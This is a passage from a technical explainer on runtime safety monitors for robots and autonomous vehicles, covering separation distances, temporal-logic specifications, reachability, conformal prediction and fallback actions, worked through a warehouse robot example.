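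The engineers could apply the same rule to the predicted gap instead of the present one. Continuing for one more cycle, then slowing, then stopping uses up 4.10 metres in the worst case. The smallest future gap will therefore be between 0.15 and 0.45 metres, and the lower end of this range is below the required 0.3 metres. The monitor picks the least disruptive action for which the worst predicted trajectory still has a robustness value of zero or more. For quantities that are dangerous when high, such as the pressure in a boiler, the monitor checks the upper end of the range instead.

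The drawback of this caution is that the robot slows earlier as the error grows. With an error of 15 centimetres, it starts to slow at a measured gap of 4.55 metres, and with an error of 1 metre it would start at 5.40 metres. Computing a range that is narrow but still reliable is a separate subject.

Signal temporal logic can also state what should follow an event, which gives testers something to check:

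$$\square\,\big(d < 4.40 \;\Rightarrow\; \lozenge_{[0,\,1.05]}\; v \le 0.5\big)$$

Whenever the gap falls below 4.40 metres, the speed $v$ must drop to 0.5 m/s or less within 1.05 seconds. This allows 0.1 seconds until the next check, 0.2 for the reaction and 0.75 for braking.

### Speed and separation monitoring

Factories in which people work beside robot arms use much the same arithmetic. Under speed and separation monitoring, an arm may keep moving near a person as long as the distance between them stays above a protective separation distance. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 gave a formula for this distance in 2016:

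$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

$S_h$ is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops, $S_r$ is how far the robot moves during its reaction time, and $S_s$ is the robot's stopping distance. $C$, the intrusion distance, is how far a hand or foot can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

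*Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) writes out the sum for constant braking and combines the last three terms into a single allowance $C$, which gives the braking formula for a robot and a walking person, plus $C$. With $C$ = 0.3, the result for the warehouse robot is 3.62 metres, the same as in the calculation for the stop. Nothing in the formula corresponds to the 4.04 metres, because it only determines whether the robot could stop. The formula also includes the sensor errors in the distance, whereas the table above accounts for them by using the lower end of the range. A designer who did both would count the errors twice.

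*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218. It reports that the formulas have moved from the technical specification into Annex L of ISO 10218-2, a binding part of the standard, and that the new edition links them more closely to the reliability requirements for safety-related control systems. ISO 10218-2 does not cover the mobility hazards of robots mounted on mobile platforms or driverless trucks, so it is only a useful comparison for the warehouse robot.

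The resulting distance depends heavily on the formula's inputs. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives about 0.35 metres for a slow arm at a small workstation, assuming the person approaches at no more than 0.8 m/s. According to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), 1.6 m/s is the value to use when nobody measures the person's speed. That would raise the distance to about 0.53 metres.

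Mistakes can also arise when the terms are inconsistent with each other. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* calculates a required distance of 0.236 metres, before sensor allowances, for a robot with a speed of 5 m/s, a stopping time of 100 milliseconds and a stopping distance of 50 millimetres. But a robot that brakes steadily from 5 m/s in 100 milliseconds travels 250 millimetres, so the required distance should be about 0.44 metres. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) uses half the robot's top speed in its terms to account for braking. This is right for the braking phase, but the robot is still moving at full speed during the reaction time. In the warehouse, using half speed throughout would make the stopping threshold 20 centimetres too small.

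*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* leaves out the stopping distance because its framework is designed to avoid stops. For the warehouse robot, this would remove a metre. The paper is stricter about reaction times, which it says must include worst-case computing times and the effects of hardware faults, so an average of 0.2 seconds would not be good enough for the table above.

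Engineers can also solve the formula for the robot's speed, which gives a speed limit for every gap. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give this classical limit as

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (a_sT_r)^2 - 2a_s(C - d)} - a_sT_r - v_h$$

Here $d$ is the gap, $v_h$ the person's speed towards the robot, $T_r$ the reaction time, $a_s$ the braking rate and $C$ the combined allowance. The warehouse robot may drive at 2 m/s when the gap is 3.62 metres and at about 1.1 m/s when it is 2 metres, but must stand still at 0.62 metres. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement, where a laser scanner monitors two fields around a robot arm. The arm moves at its normal speed while the outer warning field is clear, slows linearly as someone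 crosses that field towards the inner protective field, and stops when they enter the protective field.

For the warehouse robot, a straight line from 2 m/s at 3.62 metres down to zero at 0.62 metres never exceeds the speed limit, but the robot couldn't follow it. With a person walking towards it, the robot would have to start slowing at 2.4 m/s², and its brakes can manage only 2 m/s². The line would have to begin further out.

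Parma and colleagues criticise the classical limit for assuming that the person keeps walking at constant speed and that the gap is smallest only once the robot has stopped. Their method uses the person's measured acceleration and calculates when during the stop the gap would be smallest. In a simulation of 15,000 seconds, a robot arm under the classical limit ran at 15% of its intended speed on average and completed 41 laps of its task, while an arm under one of their two controllers completed 994. The acceleration data doesn't explain all of this difference, because the faster arm could also swerve, and strayed far from its path, while the arm under the classical limit had to wait on its path.

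### Rules that keep the table sound

Every possible input must lead to exactly one action, and the boundaries between ranges are easy to get wrong. In *Monitoring RAS operation*, guidance from the University of York on robots and autonomous systems, Wang, Wang and colleagues describe a camera system that draws a box around the robot and another around the operator. It rates the situation "safe" if the overlap is below a threshold S, "potential" if it is between S and a second threshold D, and "dangerous" if it is above D. In their example S is 0. Overlap cannot be negative, so the rule as written never rates a situation "safe". The text makes the intended meaning clear, but a program would apply the inequality as written.

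The scanner may also return no value. In most programming languages, any comparison between a number and "not a number" is false, so a missing gap reading would match none of the three rows and trigger no action. A final row that orders a stop in all other cases prevents this. Parma and colleagues' second controller has such a rule and brakes as hard as it can whenever it fails to find a safe command.

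Two events can occur together. If one person is 4.2 metres ahead and another is 3.8 metres away to the side, the table gives a slowdown for one and a stop for the other, and the robot can take the stricter action. That doesn't work when the two actions are incompatible, for example when the robot should stop for a person ahead but also drive clear of a closing fire door. Engineers have to decide in advance which event has priority, and check that the lower-priority hazard is tolerable while the robot responds to the other.

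When a person stands about 4.4 metres away, the measured gap can flicker between 4.38 and 4.42 metres, and the robot would slow down and speed up several times a second. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which uses different thresholds for starting and ending an action. The robot could slow down when the gap falls below 4.40 metres but speed up again only after the gap has stayed above 5 metres for a second. The extra distance must be added to the threshold for speeding up, because lowering the threshold for slowing down would leave the robot less room than it needs.

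Some events should stay active after their condition has passed, which engineers call latching. If the robot stops for a person who then steps into a blind spot beside its wheels, the scanner will measure a clear aisle, and without a latch the robot would drive off. Many factories surround a robot arm with a light curtain that stops it when someone crosses, as *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) explains. If sensors can track the person continuously, the arm may resume by itself once the person is far enough away. ISO 10218-2 has a clause and an annex on restart interlocks, which prevent a machine from starting again before someone resets it.

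The slowdown needs a latch for a different reason. Suppose the monitor triggers a slowdown at a gap of 4.04 metres. A tenth of a second later, before the brakes have responded, the gap can be 3.68 metres. The table would then require a stop, so the robot would rarely complete a slowdown. The monitor therefore has to record that a slowdown is under way and use thresholds that shrink as the robot slows. Once the robot is down to 0.5 m/s, it has to stop only if the gap falls below about 1.4 metres.

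### Approvals that expire

Permission to continue is valid only for the time in which the gap could shrink to 4.04 metres. That is 0.1 seconds from a gap of 4.40 metres and 0.3 seconds from 5.12 metres. The robot must not use a verdict after this time, even if the next one is late.

Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, studied this problem in systems where a large language model approves each action. Such a model can take two seconds to answer, during which the warehouse robot and the person would get 7.2 metres closer. Shraga and colleagues give each approval a lifetime, estimated by dividing the present margin by the recent rate of change. They tested this in five simulated systems, including a sensor network and a job dispatcher. After eight steps, between 3.4% and 24.7% of the correct approvals had become wrong without lifetimes, compared with at most 1.8% with them.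 Part of this improvement may come from blocking more actions overall.

The rate of change can rise above its recent value, as Shraga and colleagues acknowledge. If the person has been standing still, the gap shrinks by only 0.2 metres per cycle, and an approval given at 5.12 metres would seem valid for five cycles. If the person then starts walking, it is valid for three. A monitor that protects people should use the worst-case rate.

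An approval can also become wrong while it is still recent. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) examines commands that reach a machine just after an operator has paused it. In the experiments, checking commands against a copy of the machine's state always left an interval in which a pause could go undetected. Only a check inside the controller that holds the original state removed that interval. If the operator had already released the pause, the controller detected it only when each command carried the version number of the state it was based on. For the warehouse robot, this suggests putting the last check on the robot rather than on a central fleet computer.

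### Deriving the monitor from a proof

An engineer who calculates thresholds by hand can make an arithmetic mistake, and even correctly calculated thresholds are unreliable if they assume a dry floor and the floor is wet. ModelPlex deals with both problems by using a theorem prover to derive the monitor's conditions from a proof.

It starts from a model with two parts that alternate, a controller that picks a command from a permitted set and the physics that follows for at most a time $\varepsilon$. Engineers first prove that every run of this model stays safe. The proof applies to the real machine only as long as the machine behaves like the model, so the monitor checks whether it does. If $\alpha$ is the model, $x$ the previous measurement and $x^+$ the new one, the question at each cycle is whether

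$$\langle \alpha \rangle\,(x = x^+)$$

holds, meaning that at least one run of the model leads from the old state to the new one.

A computer can't evaluate this directly in a few milliseconds, because $\alpha$ contains loops and differential equations. The theorem prover therefore simplifies it beforehand. It works through the model, proves whatever is always true, and leaves the conditions that depend on measurements. The monitor consists of these remaining conditions, which are plain arithmetic.

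A water tank is a simple example. The controller chooses a net inflow $f$, and the level $x$ must never exceed $m$. The remaining conditions are

$$-1 \le f^+ \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}, \qquad x^+ = x + f^+t^+, \qquad 0 \le t^+ \le \varepsilon$$

and that the level is never negative. The chosen inflow must be too small to overfill the tank before the next decision, the level must have changed as the inflow predicts, and the time since the last decision, $t^+$, must not exceed $\varepsilon$.

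ModelPlex produces a controller monitor and a separate model monitor for the physics. For the warehouse robot, the controller monitor would reject a command to hold 2 m/s at a gap of 4.2 metres. The model monitor would compare successive measurements. If a person has moved 0.4 metres in a tenth of a second, they are running at 4 m/s and the model's limit of 1.6 m/s is wrong, so the robot should stop even if the person is still 8 metres away. If the robot has braked fully but lost only half the expected speed, the floor is probably wet. Mitsch and colleagues show how to turn their own proofs about ground robots into such monitors.

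The model monitor detects a deviation only after it has happened, so ModelPlex adds a prediction monitor, which checks whether the next state would still be safe if the physics departed from the model by up to a set amount. The method's main assumption is that deviations stay within this limit, because no monitor can guarantee safety if the physics can depart from the model without limit between two checks. The checks must also run at least once every $\varepsilon$ seconds, and the sensors must measure every quantity used in the monitor conditions.

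A monitor that checked the water-level equation exactly would report a violation at almost every check, because no sensor is exact. Engineers therefore have to include the expected errors in the model before they prove it safe. Larger allowances for error make the monitor more tolerant of noise, but a robot, for example, must then keep larger distances for the proof to hold, so it slows down earlier.

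### What a specification can miss

A specification should require the robot to make progress as well as stay safe. A robot that never leaves its charging station satisfies the requirement to keep 0.3 metres from people while moving, so a monitor that stopped the robot all day would meet a specification with only that requirement. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also prove that their safe robots can still reach a destination and get through a crossing.

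A formal requirement also assigns responsibility. Mitsch and colleagues define a version of safety for robots that can't see all around them, in which the robot must avoid collisions in front and to the sides, while anything that hits it from behind is responsible for the collision. This is reasonable for a robot that drives forwards. If somebody later adds a reverse gear without changing the specification, the robot could back into a person and still meet the requirement.

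The gap $d$ in the formula is the distance to a person, but the monitor only has the distance to what its sensors detect. Lin and colleagues assume that their monitor has the exact position of every obstacle. Wang and colleagues discard every detection with a network confidence below 80%, for safety. An operator detected with 79% confidence is then left out of the calculation, but may be included again with the next camera image. Wang and colleagues warn against using the system as the only protection.

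Nobody can prove that a hazard analysis is complete. For example, the firm stop that keeps the robot 0.3 metres from the person may also throw an unsecured box from the robot onto the person's feet. The robustness value would still be positive, because the formula does not include the box.

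## Predicting the range of future behaviour

Suppose the robot's monitor predicts that in one second the gap to the person will be between 2.2 and 4.2 metres. The range may be guaranteed to contain the true gap as long as the robot and person stay within stated limits. It may instead come from a method whose ranges contain the true gap 95% of the time. Or it may come from a neural network trained on past encounters, with no known error rate. Papers call all three a range or a bound, but they rest on different assumptions and fail in different ways.

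### Worst-case sets

A reachable set contains every state that a system can reach within a given time, from any possible starting state and under any disturbance within the assumed limits. For the gap between robot and person, this set is an interval, which a short calculation can project forwards in time.

Say the scanner measures a gap of 6 metres and may be wrong by 15 centimetres. The robot drives at 1.95 to 2.05 m/s, and the person walks towards it at anything from 0 to 1.6 m/s. The gap then shrinks by between 1.95 and 3.65 metres per second. The lower end of the interval falls at the faster rate and the upper end at the slower one:

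| Time (s) | Lower end (m) | Upper end (m) | Width (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.85 | 6.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 5.12 | 5.76 | 0.64 |
| 1.0 | 2.20 | 4.20 | 2.00 |
| 2.0 | −1.45 | 2.25 | 3.70 |

A negative lower end means contact is possible. Nearly all of the growth comes from not knowing how fast the person will walk, so a better scanner would barely reduce it.

A car that steers is harder to predict, because its direction of travel depends on its heading, which is itself uncertain. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) predicts the motion of a one-tenth-scale model racing car whose state is two position coordinates, speed and heading. The software encloses the present state in a box, with one interval per variable. It calculates how far each side of the box could move in a short time step, shifts the sides outwards by that much,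 and repeats this from the new box until it reaches the horizon, the latest time it predicts. If any box touches a wall, an obstacle or the boxes predicted for another car, the monitor switches to the fallback.

Boxes are quick to compute but contain states the car can't reach. A car turning left might end up far ahead or far to the left, and the box around both positions also includes the corner that is far ahead and far left. The next step starts from the whole box, including that corner, so the excess grows. Shorter steps reduce the excess. The software first covers a one-second horizon in ten steps, then repeatedly halves the step length and starts again, as long as its 25-millisecond limit allows. Even the coarsest pass includes every state that the model allows, so the later passes only remove false alarms. On the car's small onboard computer, the calculation took about 10 milliseconds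 on average.

Musau and colleagues tested the monitor in simulation with three main controllers, each in twelve settings with five one-minute runs per setting. Added up over the settings, these are the runs with a collision:

| Main controller | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a planned path | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Neural network steering from camera images | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
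| Steers into the widest gap | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The gap-seeking controller in the last row did worse with the monitor. All ten of its collisions happened at the lowest speed with two opponents, where it had none without the monitor. The fallback was a slower, unverified version of the same controller, so the monitor could predict correctly and still switch to a controller that crashed the car. Musau and colleagues state that their guarantee covers the reachable set, not the system as a whole. A much longer prediction horizon eliminated the remaining collisions, but the fallback then drove far more of the time.

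They also found that allowing for 30% uncertainty in the parameters of the car's motion model increased the median area of the set from 2.9 to 24 and reduced the neural network's share of the driving from 80% to 45%. With 45% uncertainty and a position estimated from sensors, the area reached 2,443 and the network drove 1.6% of the time, so the set was correct but too large to be useful.

Limits that are too narrow are more dangerous than limits that are too wide, because the predicted range still looks correct. Musau and colleagues assumed that the other cars would keep their speed and direction for the next second, so a car that swerves leaves its predicted boxes. A person who runs in the warehouse also leaves their predicted range.

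### Prediction without a model

Computing a reachable set requires equations of motion, which a company that buys in its controller may not have. Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, predict from recent measurements alone. They estimate the current speed from the last two measurements, the acceleration from the last three, and so on, and insert these estimates into a Taylor polynomial, the standard way to extend a smooth curve from its value and derivatives at one point:

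$$x(t+s) \approx x_0 + s\,\nabla x_0 + \frac{s^2}{2}\,\nabla^2 x_0 + \dots$$

Here $x_0$ is the latest measurement, $s$ is how far ahead to predict, and $\nabla x_0$ and $\nabla^2 x_0$ are the estimated speed and acceleration.

Suppose the warehouse robot is already braking and the last three gaps, measured a tenth of a second apart, were 5.00, 4.66 and 4.34 metres. The gap changed at −3.4 m/s and then at −3.2 m/s, which gives an acceleration of 2 m/s². The formula predicts a gap of 4.34 − 1.60 + 0.25 = 2.99 metres half a second ahead, close to the true value of 3.04 metres under steady braking. A prediction from speed alone gives 2.74 metres, which might trigger a needless stop.

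Henzinger and colleagues prove a bound on the error. For a polynomial of degree $l$ and measurements $\tau$ seconds apart, it has the form

$$|\text{error}| \le \frac{B\,s^{\,l+1}}{(l+1)!} + O(\tau)$$

where $B$ is the largest value that the next derivative takes during the predicted interval, and $O(\tau)$ stands for terms that shrink in proportion to $\tau$. In the example, $l$ is 2 and $B$ limits how quickly the acceleration can change. If that limit is 10 m/s³, the first term is 21 centimetres at half a second and 1.67 metres at one second.

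With a justified value of $B$, the prediction becomes a worst-case range. But $B$ can't be determined from the measurements, which only show how abruptly the system has moved so far. The bound also holds only if the motion is smooth, which it isn't when the network switches the robot from full speed to full braking between two cycles. The estimate is also sensitive to measurement noise. A one-centimetre error in the middle of the three gaps changes the estimated acceleration by 2 m/s², as much as the robot's deceleration under full braking. With a 15-centimetre error, the estimate would be useless without heavy smoothing.

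In their experiments, Henzinger and colleagues used the predicted path itself, without adding the error bound. They compared it with time-to-collision, a common method that assumes a vehicle keeps its present speed and direction. The test vehicles were simulated racing cars with 70 different controllers, and a violation meant coming within half a metre of the track's edge. In each cell, the first number is the share of violations predicted and the second is the share of safe cases without an alarm:

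| Controller and look-ahead | Taylor prediction | Time-to-collision |
|---|---|---|
| Path-following, 0.5 s | 99.9% / 98.6% | 95.4% / 95.8% |
| Path-following, 1 s | 99.1% / 90.1% | 87.0% / 76.4% |
| Gap-seeking, 0.5 s | 99.3% / 94.6% | 80.8% / 98.2% |
| Gap-seeking, 1 s | 99.7% / 73.8% | 91.1% / 80.2% |

The Taylor method raised more false alarms than the simpler method with the gap-seeking controllers, which steer more jerkily. In a simulated F-16 flying near its altitude limits, neither method missed a violation, but the Taylor method raised about 20,000 false alarms, compared with 298,000 for the simpler method. These are good results for a method that takes a millisecond or two per prediction and needs no knowledge of the controller, but they come from simulated states without the sensor noise of a real scanner.

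### Conformal prediction: a range with a stated probability

Conformal prediction takes any predictor, good or bad, and uses its past errors to put a range around its next prediction. The common version is called split conformal prediction because it keeps some recorded runs, the calibration runs, out of the predictor's training.

For the warehouse robot, engineers could take 99 recorded encounters and compare, in each, the gap predicted one second ahead with the gap that followed. They then sort the 99 errors by size. For $n$ errors and an error level $\alpha$, *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives the position of the error to use as

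$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With $n = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, $k$ is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 40 centimetres and the predictor now gives 3.0 metres, the range is 2.6 to 3.4 metres.

If the new encounter is of the same kind as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when sorted by size with the 99 old errors. In 95 of those places, it is no larger than the 95th smallest old error, so the range contains the true gap with a probability of at least 95%. This holds for any error distribution and any predictor, but a poor predictor produces a wide range.

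The argument requires the encounters to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling old and new ones together would leave their joint probabilities unchanged. Successive measurements from one encounter are not exchangeable, because if the predictor is wrong now, it will probably be wrong in the same direction a tenth of a second later. Ninety-nine measurements from a single drive therefore cannot be treated as 99 separate calibration errors. For this reason, Lin and colleagues took one randomly chosen stretch from each recorded run.

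The range must also hold at every time step up to the horizon. If a monitor checks 20 future steps and each range is right 95% of the time, the misses could all fall in different runs, and then every run would contain one. The union bound, which adds up the separate probabilities of failure, keeps the total to at most 5% if each step has an error level of only 0.05/20 = 0.0025. At that level, keeping $k$ no larger than $n$ requires at least 399 calibration runs. With exactly 399, $k$ is also 399, so the largest calibration error at each time step sets the width, and one unusual encounter can make the range too wide.

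The original 99 runs are enough if engineers reduce each run to a single number. They can record the largest error over the 20 steps, or calibrate the robustness value directly, as Lin and colleagues do, since it already summarises the whole time window. Lin and colleagues also count only errors in the dangerous direction. It is not dangerous if a person ends up further away than predicted, so the range needs only a lower limit.

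### An average over situations

The 95% is an average over all the encounters the robot might have, so the range can be much less reliable in some encounters than in others. Suppose that in nine encounters out of ten the person walks straight down the aisle, and the range is right 99% of the time. In the tenth, somebody comes round a corner, and the range is right 59% of the time. The average is still 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%, but the range fails in about two out of five encounters at corners, where the monitor is most needed.

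Calibrating separately for corners would fix this problem, but it would require 99 recorded encounters at corners. Every further distinction, such as corners at night or corners at night with a trolley, needs its own recordings, so this can't go on indefinitely. No finite data set can support the guarantee people would most like, that the range predicted at this moment has a 95% chance of being right.

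The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets. A set of 99 encounters that happens to contain few difficult ones can leave the monitor with too narrow a range for months. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a stricter guarantee that separately limits the probability of drawing such a set. For 95% coverage with 95% confidence in the calibration, the engineers would have to use the 98th smallest of the 99 errors instead of the 95th.

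Some situations don't suit a single interval. If a person will pass the robot on either the left or the right, an interval wide enough for both also covers the middle, where the person will almost certainly not be. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (2025) addresses such cases. Other recent work applies the method in new settings. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) is a proof of concept for warning test pilots in advance, and *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) covers monitors that use camera images to check requirements that vary.

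### When conditions change

Exchangeability fails when the warehouse hires people who walk faster or polishes its floor. The monitor can also cause it to fail, because engineers typically record calibration runs before the monitor can intervene. Once the monitor starts slowing the robot down, people learn that the robot gives way and walk closer to it, so the errors no longer come from the same distribution as the calibration errors. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a similar loop, in which new safety margins change the control policies, and the changed policies can invalidate the guarantee behind the margins.

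*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) tests the finished system, with its switching in place, by running it from starting states drawn from the conditions of use and counting failures. If 1,000 runs produce no failures, its formula gives 95% confidence that at least 99.7% of such runs are safe. Any later change to the network or the monitor requires new runs.

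The other answers adjust the range:

- **Weighting** suits a change in how often situations occur. If night shifts made up a third of the calibration runs but now make up two thirds of the work, errors from night shifts count for more. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* uses this version. It needs a good estimate of the weights, and it doesn't help if people behave differently at night than they used to.
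- **Robust conformal prediction** widens the range enough to cover every distribution within a set statistical distance of the calibration data. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) then takes the worst robustness value inside the widened range and overrides the controller if it is negative. The permitted distance has to be smaller than the error level. Lin and colleagues estimated the distance in their driving experiments and found that it exceeded their error level of 10%, so the method could not give the guarantee they wanted.
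- **Adaptive conformal prediction** assumes nothing about the change and corrects the range as it goes along.

The adaptive method, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, replaces the fixed error level $\alpha$ with a working level $\alpha_t$ and updates it after every prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the last range missed the actual value and 0 if it contained it, and $\gamma$ sets the speed of correction. Lin and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.005$. A miss lowers the working level by 0.0045, which widens the next range, and a success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes therefore cancel one miss, and in the long run one range in ten misses, regardless of how the system and its environment behave.

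The theorem guarantees a miss rate close to 10% only over long runs. With these settings, it limits the share of misses over $T$ predictions to 10% plus $21/T$. At ten predictions per second, the limit is 31% after ten seconds and 12% after 100 seconds. An encounter with a walking person lasts about two seconds, or 20 predictions, for which the limit is above 100%. The guarantee would still hold if the ranges were always correct in empty aisles but missed whenever somebody walked up to the robot.

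The update also ignores the size of a miss. A gap one centimetre outside the range changes the next range as much as a gap one metre outside. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) criticises this and weights each miss by its physical consequences, so that the range widens quickly after a dangerous one. The correction still comes after the miss. And when the monitor stops the robot, which is when the prediction matters most, the adaptive method gets no direct feedback on whether the range for driving on was right.

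### Learned forecasts

Lin and colleagues combine the adaptive range with a predictor that keeps learning. A neural network predicts a vehicle's next five states from its last five. The monitor calculates the robustness value of the predicted path, subtracts the adaptive margin, and raises an alarm if the result is negative. Whenever a prediction is badly wrong, the software saves that stretch of driving, groups it with similar stretches, and trains an additional network on each group. While the vehicle drives, the monitor picks the network trained on the most similar motion. Keeping the old networks matters because a single retrained network improved on the difficult parts of the course but got worse on the rest.

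They tested this in simulation under conditions unlike the training data. Each cell gives recall, the share of violations that the monitor predicted, and then precision, the share of alarms that were right:

| Condition | Plain prediction | Adaptive range | Adaptive range with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five laser rays missing | 48% / 100% | 56% / 92% | 94% / 76% |
| Strong noise on the laser rays | 79% / 97% | 96% / 61% | 98% / 79% |
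| Five other cars on the track | 82% / 71% | 97% / 54% | 98% / 59% |

The middle entry of the first row shows that the monitor missed 44% of the violations even though the adaptive range kept its promised coverage in these tests. This is possible because coverage counts every moment of driving, most of which is uneventful. The monitor found most of the missed violations only after retraining on recordings from the same unfamiliar conditions, some of which ended in a crash. Such recordings are easy to collect in a simulator. A warehouse would also have to get them from a simulator, and would be relying on simulated people to walk like real ones.

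In *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) treat the task as time-series forecasting. Their main case is an aircraft taxiing along a runway's centreline, guided by a neural network that processes camera images. The forecaster receives the aircraft's recent distances from the centreline, the network's recent outputs, and fixed facts such as cloud cover, but it needs no access to the network's internals. It predicts several quantiles of the safety measure over the next three seconds. These include the median, which the true value should exceed half the time, and more cautious values such as the 99.5% quantile, which it should exceed once in 200 times. The monitor raises an alarm if the chosen quantile crosses the safety limit.

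These are the results for the best of the four forecasters they compared, again as recall and precision:

| Requirement | Using the median | Using the 99.5% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft within 5 m of the centreline | 98.5% / 99.3% | 100.0% / 92.4% |
| Aircraft heading within 5 degrees | 61.8% / 80.4% | 93.2% / 30.8% |
| Car within 5 m of the centreline | 62.7% / 88.0% | 98.5% / 60.5% |

The cautious quantile catches far more violations, but more than two-thirds of its alarms about the aircraft's heading are false. The first row looks almost perfect, probably because many runs were easy to predict. In those runs, the guiding network placed the centreline more than 5 metres to the side of its real position and followed it steadily, so an aircraft that was already off course would still be off course three seconds later.

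The "99.5% quantile" comes with no guarantee that the true value will exceed it only once in 200 times. It is an estimate the network learned to output, and it can be wrong under conditions that the training data lacked. The tests provide little evidence about such conditions, because Sharifi and colleagues trained on the earlier part of the recordings and tested on the later part. Conformal calibration could turn such a quantile into a range with a stated probability, within the limits described above.

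A learned model can instead be built to err on the safe side. A Markov model divides the world into a finite number of states, such as "person 4 to 5 metres away, approaching", and gives the probability of moving from each state to the next. It is a hidden Markov model if the monitor sees only noisy observations and has to infer the state. An ordinary Markov model gives the same probability to a transition seen in two cases out of three as to one seen in 2,000 out of 3,000. The method in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) stores an interval for each probability, which is wide after three cases and narrow after 3,000. The monitor then reports the highest risk that any combination of probabilities within the intervals allows. Where there is little data, the reported risk goes up, and the learning software collects more simulated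 runs.

In a test with one robot watching another, the ordinary model underestimated the risk for almost half of the observed sequences, while the interval model overestimated it nearly every time. The interval model also came closer to the ideal monitor than a regression or a conformal monitor trained on the same amount of data, although that conformal monitor was designed for systems without random behaviour. The interval model is proven not to underestimate risk only if the true probabilities lie inside the learned intervals and the chosen states capture what matters. When Skurka and colleagues withheld some variables in a toy benchmark, their monitor also underestimated some risks. One of the two largest models, with 21,520 states, didn't finish within twelve hours, and a warehouse with several people in view would need far more states.

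### How far ahead to predict

The prediction horizon has to be long enough for the fallback to take effect. The warehouse robot takes 1.3 seconds to stop on a dry floor and 2.3 seconds on a wet one, including the wait for the next check. The horizon has to be longer if the fallback relies on a person taking over instead of a brake. Sharifi and colleagues chose a three-second horizon because a human driver needs about that long to react.

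A long horizon has its own cost, which depends on what the prediction assumes about the robot. Musau and colleagues assume that the main controller's present command stays in force for the whole horizon. For the warehouse robot and a person walking towards it, the gap would shrink by 3.6 metres for every second of prediction, and the monitor would intervene as soon as the predicted gap fell below 0.3 metres:

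| Horizon (s) | Gap at which the monitor intervenes (m) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 1.0 | 3.9 |
| 1.1 | 4.3 |
| 3.0 | 11.1 |
| 12.0 | 43.5 |

The robot needs a gap of 3.98 metres to stop in time, including the distance closed before the next check. A horizon of one second is just too short, and 1.1 seconds is enough. With a horizon of three seconds, the robot stops for people 11 metres away, even though the network would have slowed down for them in time. With twelve seconds, it would hardly move while anyone was in the aisle. Under this assumption, the horizon acts as a distance threshold.

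Predicting further ahead also reduces accuracy. When Henzinger and colleagues doubled the look-ahead from 0.5 to 1 second, the share of safe cases with a false alarm rose from 1.4% to 9.9% for the path-following cars. Sharifi and colleagues got their best overall scores at three seconds and lower scores at twelve. One of their forecasters, which feeds each predicted step into the next, also slowed as the horizon grew, taking 10 milliseconds or more at twelve seconds, while the others stayed at about 2 milliseconds.

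The monitor avoids most of this if it simulates one more cycle of the network's command followed by the fallback, instead of extending the command over the whole horizon. Under passive safety, looking beyond the point where the robot stops then adds no false alarms. The monitor also doesn't need to predict the network's later commands, so the main thing left to predict is what the person will do. This works only if the robot stops when the monitor triggers the fallback, and if stopping is the right thing to do.

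## Choosing a fallback action that is safe

Stopping suits the warehouse robot because it has wheels, drives slowly and can stand in an aisle all day. For other machines, stopping can be the most dangerous fallback. An aircraft can't stop in the air, a two-legged robot falls over without power, and a stopped car can block the exit of a fire station.

A fallback action is safe if it meets three requirements. The machine must be able to carry it out from its present state, with whatever sensors, motors and power it still has. The action must end in a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which the machine can wait until somebody deals with the problem. Along the way, it must not create a hazard worse than the one that triggered it.

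SAE International, an engineers' association, defines the minimal risk condition for automated cars in its standard J3016 as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. Some risk remains because other drivers can hit a stopped car.

A state that meets the first two demands is in the recoverable set of that fallback. The third demand is easier to overlook, and it can conflict with the need to stop quickly. Suppose the warehouse robot carries a stack of boxes 1.5 metres tall and 0.3 metres deep. An evenly loaded stack tips forward when

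$$\frac{a}{g} > \frac{\text{depth}}{\text{height}}$$

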